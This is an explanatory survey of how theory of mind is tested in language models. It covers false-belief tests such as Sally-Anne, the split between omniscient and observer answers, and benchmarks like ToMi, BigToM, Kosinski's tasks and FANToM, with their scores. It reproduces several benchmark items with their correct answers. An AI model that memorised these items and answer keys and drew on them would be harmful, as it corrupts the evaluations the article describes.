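# Testing whether language models track what each observer knows, as opposed to what is true in the scene

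## What is the difference between knowing a scene and knowing what someone in it knows?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to others. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s, often with short stories in which one character misses something important. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have used similar stories to test neural networks, and more recently large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. The model normally receives the whole story, including parts that some characters never saw. To answer a question about what a character believes, it has to ignore anything in the story that the character doesn't know.

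Suppose Ana and Ben are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Ana leaves, and Ben then moves the milk to the pantry. The milk is now in the pantry, but Ana will look for it in the fridge, because Ben moved it after she left and nobody has told her. Both facts can be inferred from the text, but a reader who tracks only where the milk is will wrongly say that Ana will look in the pantry.

A scene description is any text, dialogue, image or video from which a model learns what happened. An observer is a character whose knowledge is in question. The four sentences form an omniscient description because they contain every event, including the one Ana missed. Without the last sentence, they would form an observer-limited description, which contains only what one observer perceived or heard from others.

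An omniscient description puts the model in the position of an all-seeing narrator, which *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) calls an omniscient observer. Not all narrators are all-seeing. Literary scholars distinguish the person who tells a story from the person whose perception, knowledge or feeling the reader can access. The term for the second is focalization, which *FocalLens* (2026) traces to Gérard Genette. A novelist could tell the kitchen story in the third person but from Ana's perspective, and the reader would then learn nothing about the pantry. The model has access to every event in the description but to nothing outside it, so if Ben drank some of the milk and the text omits this, the model has no more information about it than Ana does.

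### The false-belief test

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the pattern of the kitchen story in 1983. In their best-known scenario, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves the chocolate to a drawer, Maxi returns, and the child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look for it. Maxi has a false belief, one that no longer matches the scene. The abstract of the 1983 study, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, gives the results for two such stories. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds correctly pointed to the first location in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. When the 4- to 6-year-olds erred, they had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases, so poor memory explains few of their errors.

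The kind of error matters as much as the rate. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that preschool children go from below chance to above chance as they get older. A child guessing between the cupboard and the drawer would be right half the time, but three-year-olds often do worse because they name the drawer, where the chocolate really is.

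Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 for a study of autistic children, and their version became the standard one, the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back. The experimenter then asks three questions:

- Where will Sally look for her marble? This is the belief question, about what an observer thinks or will do because of it.
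- Where is the marble really? This is the reality question, about how things now stand.
- Where was the marble in the beginning? This is the memory question, about how things stood earlier.

The last two questions are controls. A child who answers "basket" to both the first and second questions has probably lost track of the marble, so the first answer is no evidence that the child understands what Sally believes. Wellman and colleagues note that researchers often keep only the children who answer the controls correctly. Benchmark designers can do something similar with a joint score, which counts a scene as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

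In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) adapted the test for neural networks and replaced the marble with milk that moves from a fridge to a pantry. The example of Ana and Ben's kitchen uses the same scenario with different names.

### Events and perceivers

We can make the difference between the two answers exact by listing the scene's events in order and noting beside each event its perceivers, the observers who saw or heard it.

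| Event | What happens | Perceivers |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ana and Ben are in the kitchen | Ana, Ben |
| e2 | The milk is in the fridge | Ana, Ben |
| e3 | Ana leaves | Ana, Ben |
| e4 | Ben moves the milk to the pantry | Ben |

Call the whole list E. For an observer x, let E(x) be the sub-list of events that have x among their perceivers, in the original order. For questions about the milk, let answer(L) be the last location of the milk in a list L, or "does not know" if L contains no location for it. Then:

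- answer(E) = pantry. This is the omniscient answer, which follows from all the events.
- E(Ana) = (e1, e2, e3), so answer(E(Ana)) = fridge. This is the observer answer for Ana.
- E(Ben) = (e1, e2, e3, e4) = E, so answer(E(Ben)) = pantry. This is the observer answer for Ben.

A question is diagnostic if its omniscient answer and its observer answer differ. "Where will Ana look?" is diagnostic, but "Where will Ben look?" is not, because a model that always reports the milk's true location will get it right. A correct answer about Ben is therefore no evidence that the model considered what he saw. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) gives the same reason for the design of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child who ascribes a false belief to Sally cannot simply be reporting what is true. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term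 "omniscient-state bias" for the error of giving the omniscient answer to a question about an observer.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related criterion for its program-generated stories. It counts a question as "interesting" if the answer depends on which person the question is about. The two criteria usually pick out the same scenes, but a question can meet one without meeting the other. "Where will Ben look?" is interesting, since the same question about Ana has a different answer, but it is not diagnostic. If Ana and Ben had both left before the cat knocked the milk onto the floor, "Where will Ana look?" would be diagnostic but not interesting, because Ben would look in the fridge too.

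The rule "take the last location in the sub-list" assumes that Ana, who gets no news about the milk after she leaves, goes on believing what she believed before. Braüner and colleagues call this the principle of inertia, meaning that a belief persists until its holder receives information to the contrary. Lei and colleagues build it into their procedure. Where an observer could not see the state of the scene, they copy the observer's previous belief forward and revise it only with events the observer perceived. The assumption is sensible for milk over ten minutes, but it would be a poor one if Ana had been away for a month, or if she knew that Ben always puts the milk in the pantry.

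The set of perceivers for each event must also be worked out from the scene, because a set fixed in advance can be wrong when the story changes. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) formalises the Sally-Anne test in dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how beliefs change as events occur. In its first version, the event "Anne moves the marble" specifies that Anne sees the transfer and that to Sally it is as if nothing had happened. This gives the right answer for the standard story, but if Sally never leaves the room, the same event still gives her a false belief about a marble that moved in front of her. Bolander fixed this by making the perceivers depend on who can see whom when the event occurs. In the kitchen, likewise, deleting e3 must add Ana to the perceivers of e4.

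Other researchers include a record of who perceived each event in the data itself. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses Percept-ToMi, a set of stories with this information, and *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark built on films, uses a language model to list the participants and witnesses of every event in a scene. Tests also differ in what a person learns on entering a room. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally returns and still believes that the marble is in the basket. In the stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues, all containers are transparent, and anyone who enters a room immediately learns where everything is. Under that convention, Ana would lose her false belief as soon as she walked back into the kitchen.

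Speech has to be handled differently from movement. If Ben phones Ana and says that the milk is in the pantry, the call is a fifth event, which both of them perceive, and Ana's answer changes to "pantry" although she never saw the move. But if Ben says that the milk is on the table, the call must not change the omniscient answer. Lei and colleagues therefore sort events into persistent ones, which change the facts of the scene, and transient ones, such as claims and questions, which can change only what people believe. The rule for answer(E) then uses only the persistent events. For Ana, it uses both kinds and assumes that she trusts Ben.

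### False belief, true belief and ignorance

Small changes to the scene give Ana different states of mind.

| Scene | Omniscient answer | Observer answer for Ana | Ana's state | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves, then Ben moves the milk to the pantry | pantry | fridge | false belief | yes |
| Ana stays and watches Ben move it | pantry | pantry | true belief | no |
| Ana leaves, then Ben moves it to the pantry and back again | fridge | fridge | true belief | no |
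| Ana leaves before Ben brings any milk home, and he puts it in the pantry | pantry | does not know | ignorance | yes |

An item can be diagnostic only if the observer misses an event, but missing one is not enough. In the third row, Ana misses two events and is still right by luck.

False belief and ignorance are easy to confuse because in both cases Ana does not know that the milk is in the pantry. If she has a false belief, her sub-list includes an outdated location for the milk, whereas if she is ignorant, it includes no location at all. The question "Where does Ana think the milk is?" distinguishes the two cases, but "Does Ana know where the milk is?" does not, because the answer is "no" in both. "Where will Ana look?" works badly for ignorance, because people keep milk in the fridge and someone with no idea where it is may well look there first.

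The second row is a true-belief control, a matched version of the scene in which the observer perceives the change. It is needed because, in the original story, the fridge is the correct answer to both the belief question and the memory question. A model that answered every belief question with the first location would be correct on that story, and could also pass the reality and memory questions if it recognised their wording. It would fail the control, in which Ana stays in the kitchen.

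Psychologists first used this control to check that young children who fail false-belief tests are not just confused by the story. Three-year-olds typically pass it. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) discusses the odd finding that children from about 4 to 7 pass the false-belief version but fail the control. One explanation is that they use a shortcut: a person who has seen everything will act correctly, and anyone else will make a mistake. Ana has been out of the room, so a child using the shortcut answers "fridge" without thinking about what she believes. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer in the third row, where Ana missed something but is still right. The other explanation is that the control question is so obvious that older children suspect a trick.

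Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments to decide between the two explanations. The difficulty disappeared when the test had no spoken questions and, under some conditions, when the experimenter warned the children that some questions were meant for much younger children. It remained when the person asking the question did not know the answer. On balance, this favours the second explanation, because a child who had only the shortcut should fail however the experimenter puts the question. But the experiments tested children, so they do not rule out that a language model relies on the shortcut.

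### Beliefs about beliefs

Ben's belief about what Ana believes is a second-order belief. Suppose that Ana, after leaving, watches through the window as Ben moves the milk, and that Ben does not notice her. She is now a perceiver of e4 and will look in the pantry, but Ben thinks she will look in the fridge. Ben's prediction cannot be calculated from a single set of perceivers for each event, because Ana is in the set for e4. The calculation requires the set as Ben believes it to be, which does not include her.

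Lei and colleagues find the answer by repeating the first-order procedure. They construct Ben's perspective from the full sequence of events, then construct Ana's perspective from Ben's. Ben thinks Ana was out of the room and saw nothing, so he expects her to believe the milk is still in the fridge. Braüner and colleagues analyse the same twist in a Sally-Anne story where Sally peeks through the keyhole. Typically developing children can usually solve this version from about the age of six, roughly two years after the ordinary one.

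### Other names for the same things

Researchers have not settled on common labels. Kim and colleagues call the two answers to a belief question "omniscient-view" and "PersonX-centric", where PersonX is the character who was absent. Lei and colleagues distinguish a global perspective from a character perspective. Jeon and Lee use "event hiding" for the step that removes the events an observer missed, and note that others call it perspective-taking.

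*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses "omniscient" in a second sense, to describe how a conversation is simulated. In an omniscient simulation, one model writes every speaker's lines with access to all their private goals, while in a non-omniscient simulation, a separate model plays each character and receives only that character's information.

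## How do story benchmarks separate questions about the scene from questions about an observer?

A researcher learns little from one question about one story, because a model can arrive at the right word in many ways. An early benchmark, from 2017, had this weakness. Erin Grant, Aida Nematzadeh and Thomas Griffiths rewrote the Sally-Anne test in the format of bAbI, a set of toy tasks in which a neural network reads a few short sentences and answers a question about them. They tested only first-order beliefs, such as where Sally thinks the milk is, and a network passed a task if it got one question right. A year later, Nematzadeh and colleagues added second-order questions and questions about the scene itself, and asked each type of question about three kinds of story.

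### Three stories and four questions

Transferred to Ana and Ben's kitchen, the stories are:

- **True belief.** Ana and Ben are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Ben moves it to the pantry while Ana is there.
- **False belief.** Ana leaves before Ben moves the milk.
- **Second-order false belief.** Ana leaves, Ben moves the milk, and then Ben leaves too. Ana comes back and sees the milk in the pantry, because all containers in these stories are transparent. Ben doesn't know that she has seen it.

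The containers are transparent, so the stories don't need a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", which a network could learn to use as a cue for the answer. Each story can be paired with any of the four questions, which makes twelve combinations.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
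| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order belief: where will Ana look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order belief: where does Ben think Ana will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

Three of the six belief cells are diagnostic: both belief questions in the false-belief story, and the second-order question in the last story.

A benchmark needs all of these cells to detect models that ignore the characters. A model that always names the milk's last location gets every reality question right, along with the three belief questions whose answer is "pantry", but fails every diagnostic item. A model that always names the first location gets the opposite results. Each scores 50% on the belief questions, which is chance level. But the first-location model would get a perfect belief score if the set contained only false-belief stories, as would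 the last-location model if it contained only true-belief stories.

The balance is less effective against a model that also uses the wording of the question. Such a model can answer the memory and reality questions correctly without using any information about Ana or Ben. It can also exploit the fact that "pantry" is the more common answer to the first-order question and "fridge" to the second-order one. The scores below are calculated from the twelve cells.

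| Strategy | Belief questions right | All questions right | Stories with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the last location | 3 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 3 |
| Always the first location | 3 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 3 |
| Last location, except for memory questions | 3 of 6 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| First location, except for reality questions | 3 of 6 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| Most common answer for each type of question | 4 of 6 | 10 of 12 | 1 of 3 |

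The last strategy scores 83% without using anything that distinguishes one story from another. But it solves only one story in three, because each story has a different pair of belief answers and a fixed pair can match at most one story.

A high overall average can hide failures on particular questions, as results from 2018 showed. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 10,000 examples and then tested them on texts that strung several stories together. A memory network, which stores each sentence and learns which ones to consult for a given question, averaged 82%. But when the story involved a false belief, it correctly said where the character would look only 17% of the time. A variant with a separate memory for each character, containing only the sentences for which that character was present, got 56% on the same item. A third design, the recurrent entity network, failed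 none of the belief questions but got only about three quarters of the memory questions right, a weakness that a test without memory questions would not have revealed.

### ToMi and the joint score

Each test text of 2018 came with only one question, so the reality question could not serve as a control for a belief answer about the same story. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, objected to this. They had a further reason to distrust the older data, since a short program that never identifies the characters could solve all of it. Their replacement, ToMi, has more randomised stories and asks six questions about every one:

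- where the object is
- where it was in the beginning
- where character A will look for it
- where character B will look for it
- where A believes B will look
- where B believes A will look

Le and colleagues combine the six answers into a joint score. Let S be the set of stories and Q(s) the questions about story s, and let correct(q) be 1 if the model's answer to q matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. Then

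joint(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ(s in S) Π(q in Q(s)) correct(q)

Multiplying the scores for a story's questions gives 1 if every answer is right and 0 if any is wrong. The joint score is the average of these products across stories. If a model answers all six questions correctly in one story and five of six in another, its average accuracy is 11 out of 12, or 92%, but its joint score is 50%.

If every question had two possible answers and a model guessed each one independently, it would average 50% on the questions but answer all six correctly for 1 story in 64 (about 1.6%). A model that knew the answers to the memory and reality questions and guessed the four belief questions would average 67% and answer all six correctly for 1 story in 16 (about 6%).

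The networks that had done well on the older data did much worse on ToMi. The figures are percentages.

| Network | Average | Joint score | First-order questions without a false belief | First-order questions with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 77 | 44 | 85 | 13 |
| Relation network | 86 | 57 | 96 | 10 |
| Recurrent entity network | 91 | 67 | 94 | 55 |

A network choosing at random between two containers would be right about half the time. The memory and relation networks were right on roughly one false-belief question in ten, so they were probably not guessing. Like the three-year-olds in the Sally-Anne test, they seem to have named the object's true location most of the time.

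The joint scores are higher than they would be if errors fell at random. A network that is right 91% of the time on each of six independent questions should answer all six correctly in about 55% of the stories, but the recurrent entity network did so in 67%. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain stories, and the split by question type suggests these were the false-belief stories.

That split is also needed alongside the joint score because a model that always named the object's true location would have got about 80% of ToMi's first-order questions right. The memory network got 71% of them right overall, with 13% on those involving a false belief and 85% on the rest, so only about a fifth can have involved a false belief. The share is this low, even though Le and colleagues generated equal numbers of the three story types, because they asked about both characters, and the one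 who moves the object always knows where it is.

### BigToM: one event, seen or unseen

ToMi compares stories that differ in many details besides what the observer saw. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) also objected that its stories are ambiguous about what characters perceive and put a load on memory. Their benchmark, BigToM, starts from a causal template, a list of slots for the parts of a scene that affect one another. The slots include what the character wants, what she perceives at first, what she believes as a result, an event that changes the scene, whether she perceives that event, and what she then does. They had GPT-4 write one sentence for each slot.

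In one benchmark scene, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a drink. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The final sentence has two versions, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she does not. Everything else in the scene stays the same. If a model gives the same answer to "Does Noor believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?" in both versions, it has not used the information about whether Noor saw the swap.

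The 200 templates have 25 conditions each, which makes 5,000 items. In one type of control, the event is irrelevant to the milk: a musician starts playing while Noor works. The six conditions on which Gandhi and colleagues concentrate are the seen and unseen versions of three inferences:

- **Forward belief:** the model is told whether Noor saw the swap and has to say what she believes.
- **Forward action:** the model is told whether she saw it and has to say what she will do, which depends on a belief the story leaves out.
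- **Backward belief:** the model is told only what the character did and has to work out what she believes.

Story benchmarks credit a correct false-belief answer only if the model also solves the true-belief version, in which the observer knows what changed. For example, if Noor's oat milk is swapped without her knowing, a model that overlooked the swap would still answer "oat milk" when asked what she believes she has. If only this version were scored, the model would get credit for understanding that Noor didn't know about the swap. A model that guessed between the two options would get both versions right 25% of the time, and one that always gave the same answer would never get both right.

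The March 2023 version of GPT-4, given no examples, solved 97% of the forward-belief pairs, 79% of the forward-action pairs and 40% of the backward-belief pairs. When the story stated Noor's initial belief outright, GPT-4's accuracy on the true-belief version of the forward-belief question fell from 99% to 91%. Other models were even more prone to keep attributing the stated belief to a character who had seen it become false.

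The backward-belief result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the questions can be ambiguous. In one item, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster that she thinks contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty, and Mei dives down to collect it. The expected answer is that she still believes it contains a pearl, since otherwise she would have no reason to dive. But the story does not specify whether she saw the octopus open it. Human participants answered 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to this uncertainty.

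### Kosinski's eight scenarios

A true-belief control can remove the false belief in more than one way, and a shortcut that survives one of them may fail another. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, combined several. The test has 40 tasks, half of them about objects that someone moves and half about containers with misleading labels, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". Each task consists of a false-belief scenario, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of all four. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket:

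| Version | Where is the cat? | Where will John look? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: John leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box | box | basket |
| Present protagonist: John is there when Mark moves it | box | box |
| Informed protagonist: John is away, but Mark calls and tells him, and John believes it | box | box |
| No transfer: John is away, and Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back | basket | basket |

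The reversed versions swap the box and the basket, so a model that is biased toward one of the words will fail. For each of the eight scenarios, the model completes one sentence about the scene ("The cat jumps out of the...") and another about the character ("John will look for the cat in the..."). It must get all 16 completions right to solve the task. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in *PNAS*, still requires a model to pass all eight scenarios.

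The controls detect different shortcuts. A model that assumes anyone who has been away must be wrong fails the informed and no-transfer versions. A model that always names where John left the cat passes the no-transfer version but fails the other two controls. A model that always gives the cat's true location passes all three controls and fails only the false-belief scenario. It would get 14 of the 16 completions right, or 88%, but solve none of the tasks.

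Kosinski's results show the effect of the stricter rule. The original test, in early 2023, had no true-belief controls. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, solved 90% of its tasks. The model's score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the items in response to reviewers, and to 20% once the controls also counted. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the tasks with misleading labels and 60% of those with moved objects.

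Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with the average performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough, because studies of children do not usually apply so strict a rule. Since all 16 completions must be correct for a task to count as solved, a model that was right 98% of the time on each completion, with independent errors, would solve only about 72% of the tasks. GPT-4's failures could therefore reflect occasional errors as well as a systematic inability to follow what John knows.

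Researchers can also disagree about what passing shows. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), replying to Kosinski in the letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the controls rule out simple heuristics but ask for more controls to test explanations such as associative learning. They point out that researchers studying animals and children have had to build their case gradually, with many kinds of experiment.

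### Where the older sets stand now

The classic stories no longer separate the stronger models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* already found that GPT-4 models performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, in a comparison with 1,907 people. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All scored 100%, except Grok-3-mini on the second-order stories. The study used only three stories for each order, and some models' reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief test. But every model failed at least one of the study's altered stories.

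In a harder test, the model estimates how likely the character is to look in each of several containers, so even a slight bias towards the true location is visible. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect and showed no such bias. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini spread its probabilities over the containers, as if it had been asked where the object could be.

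Models also score near the maximum on BigToM, at least on items with a reliable answer. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) had people recheck a sample and kept only the items on which more than 90% of them agreed. Without added prompting methods, the models tested scored between 94% and 99%. GPT-4o scored 98% on these items, but only 82% in the evaluation of the same benchmark in *AutoToM* (2025). *AutoToM*'s own method, which builds an explicit probabilistic model of the character's mind, raised that score only to 87%. Flawed items probably explain part of the difference, although removing disputed items may also have left the easier ones.

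Calling ToMi "near saturation" would be misleading. Kim and colleagues used a version with reworded sentences and reported results for true and false beliefs separately. Several of the models were reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before answering. For some of these, the user can set how much effort goes into those steps. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
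|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

Like the networks of 2019, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, does well when the character knows the truth and badly otherwise. The pattern is reversed for o1 and for o3-mini at the higher effort settings. o3-mini's average is almost the same in all three rows, but at high effort it answers almost as if the character were always out of date. The average hides this effect, and the false-belief score alone would suggest that more effort had solved the problem.

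Kim and colleagues do not know why this happens. The models probably did not lose track of the scene, since all of them answered the factual questions almost perfectly. They may have learned to attribute a false belief to the observer in any story that resembles the Sally-Anne test. Ambiguous stories could also have caused some of the true-belief errors.

Models also fell short of a perfect score in later tests on ToMi. *OSCToM* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained specially for such tasks, scored 79.5%, higher than all the general models in the comparison, which had up to 32 billion. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, scored 71% on a subset of ToMi and 85% on BigToM, slightly below GPT-3.5 from 2023 on both. These averages do not show whether the two models fail on the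 same kind of belief.

Smaller models and models with no training beyond pretraining still tend to have the older weakness. *CogBattery* (2026) used matched stories and found that models averaged 77% on false beliefs and 89% on true ones, compared with about 98% on both for people. Between 16 and 34 of the models, depending on the presentation, answered all 14 main questions correctly, so the average combines models that have mastered the stories with models that haven't. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), every model, whatever its size or family, did best when the character had the same information as the reader.

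## How is the separation made in conversations?

In the Sally-Anne stories, an observer misses something because she is out of the room when an object moves. In a conversation, most events are remarks, and anyone who has stepped away doesn't hear them. FANToM, the 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, relies on this. The model reads the whole of a casual conversation among several people, some of whom leave and come back while the others keep talking.

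Kim and colleagues preferred conversations to stories because a story's narrator may state the answer, for example that Carlos did not see the apple move and so doesn't know where it is. People rarely say such things aloud. In FANToM, the clues are remarks such as "I'll go grab a coffee" and "I'm back", and the reader has to infer what the speaker missed.

### How one fact gets two answers

In the paper's main example, Kailey leaves a conversation with Linda, David and Sally to get a coffee. While she is away, the others talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back and joins in, but nobody mentions the breed again.

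Kim and colleagues produced such items automatically. InstructGPT davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote the conversations, and GPT-4 wrote the questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. A script sets a topic such as pets and two or three speakers who are meeting for the first time. As the subtopic changes, speakers leave for one of 64 listed reasons, such as an expiring parking meter, and others join or return. The instructions tell InstructGPT to make each exit and entrance explicit, and not to repeat earlier details when someone comes back.
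2. GPT-4 summarises what the others said before Kailey returned and did not mention afterwards.
3. From this summary, GPT-4 writes three factual questions that need more than a yes or no. One might be "What is the breed of Linda's dog?"
4. GPT-4 answers the question twice. Using the part of the conversation that Kailey missed, it gives the full answer, that Linda has a golden retriever. Using only the part in which Kailey took part, it gives the limited answer, that there is no information on the breed.
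5. GPT-4 turns the question into "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" and the two answers into statements about Kailey. "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" is the omniscient-view option. "Kailey does not know the breed" is the person-centred option, which is correct.

In the notation of the kitchen example, the full answer is answer(E) and the limited answer is answer(E(Kailey)). Neither is calculated by a fixed rule. GPT-4 wrote the limited answer after reading an observer-limited description, so that answer can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers check the belief answers, and removed the question sets that a worker marked as faulty, about 8.6% of the total.

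The first step also makes the answer depend only on who was there. If Kailey and Linda were old friends, Kailey might already know about the dog. However, Kim and colleagues list the lack of relationships between speakers as a limitation.

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) later recorded who perceived each utterance in FANToM's short conversations. They count a speaker as perceiving everything said between joining and leaving. For example, after Gianna says she has to change for a meeting, she still hears Sara and Javier say goodbye, but not Sara's next question, about training a dog called Bruno.

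Kailey is ignorant, which is common in FANToM because a person who misses a remark is usually left with no information, but they can also be left with misleading information. In another item, Anna tells Sabrina that reminding herself why she wanted to get fit got her through hard workouts. Gina arrives later and hears only that Anna likes energetic songs when she exercises. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with music. That is plausible, though Gina might equally have no opinion.

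A question's wording can mislead when the observer doesn't know the answer. "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" suggests that Kailey has a breed in mind. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) criticise FANToM for such questions, which presuppose a belief that the character lacks.

Jung and colleagues note that some returning speakers learn what they missed because the others tell them. These cases work as true-belief controls.

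### Six questions about the same fact

Kim and colleagues ask six types of question about each fact. For Linda's dog, they are:

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with the omniscient-view and person-centred options | The person-centred option |
| Who can answer, list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
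| Who can answer, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer to it? | Yes |
| Who has the information, list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

The yes/no questions cover each character in turn, including Kailey. The "who has the information" questions supply the breed, but for the "who can answer" questions, the model has to find the breed before working out who knows it.

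All six depend on working out who was there when the breed came up. If a model correctly identifies Linda, David and Sally as the only people who heard it, it can derive every answer in the table. Kim and colleagues therefore call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it answers some of these questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. Their joint score counts a set as solved only if the model gets the two-option belief question, both lists and all the yes/no questions right. A stricter version also requires a correct free answer.

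Being present at the end of a conversation is a poor guide to who knows something. In one item, Hazel tells Zachary and Cory which funds she invests in and then leaves, and Alec arrives after that. The correct list of people who know about her funds is Hazel, Zachary and Cory, so a model that named whoever was still talking would wrongly include Alec and leave out Hazel.

FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. Its design follows two criteria from psychology, called non-merging and mentalizing. Because of the second criterion, the wrong belief options share more words with the conversation than the right ones do.

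### Scoring free answers

Two-option questions are easy to mark, and a list is correct only if it names everyone who knows and nobody else. Free answers are harder. Kim and colleagues used SentenceBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Let v(r) be the vector of the model's response, v(p) that of the person-centred answer and v(o) that of the omniscient-view answer. The response counts as correct if

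cos(v(r), v(p)) > cos(v(r), v(o))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is larger when they point in more similar directions.

This rule only compares two distances, so it cannot reject a response that resembles neither answer. Kim and colleagues found that nonsense, such as a string of character names, could be closer to the person-centred answer and pass. They therefore also measured word overlap for the responses that passed, using the F1 score. This is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. A model has to do well on both measures.

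The results show why the second measure was necessary. When told to reason step by step, Falcon Instruct 40B, an open model, got 72% of the free answers right by distance, more than any other model, including GPT-4. But its word overlap was only 18 out of 100, and it got 13% or less on both types of list, so most of its "correct" answers were probably noise.

Word overlap ignores meaning. If the reference answer is "Kailey does not know the breed", then "She has no idea what kind of dog it is" would score 0 because it shares no words with the reference. "Kailey does know the breed" would score about 0.9, even though it means the opposite.

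### The results of 2023

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models, mostly on short excerpts containing a speaker's absence and return. Some of the results, in percentages:

| | Belief, two options | Who can answer, list | Who has the information, list | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
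| InstructGPT davinci-003 | 17.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 0.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

GPT-4 had the best joint score, 12.3%, among models that were neither specially trained nor told to reason. Its score fell to 4.5% when the model was given the whole conversation. Scores also varied over time, and the same version of GPT-4 got 4.1% on the short excerpts when Kim and colleagues retested it in October.

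InstructGPT scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the belief question, so it must usually have chosen the omniscient-view option. Yet it was better than GPT-4 at listing who could answer the factual question. These two results are hard to explain together if both answers come from a single record of who heard what.

Models score lower on lists than on yes/no questions partly because a list is correct only if the model is right about every person. FANToM has 2,689 yes/no questions about who can answer and 2,689 about who has the information, covering 703 facts, or about 3.8 people per fact. GPT-4's F1 scores were 86 on the first kind and 90 on the second. If these were its accuracies and its errors were independent, it would have given the complete list about 56% and 68% of the time. It did so 38% and 36% of the time, so the format also had an effect of its own.

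Training on FANToM raised scores on individual questions more than consistency across them. After training on conversations about other topics, Google's Flan-T5-XL did as well as people on the two-option belief question, but it answered the full set of questions correctly only about half the time.

Second-order questions, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed, were not harder than first-order ones. GPT-4 got 67% right, compared with 64% of the first-order questions. This may be because David knows Kailey was away, so the answer is usually the same as for the first-order question about what Kailey believes.

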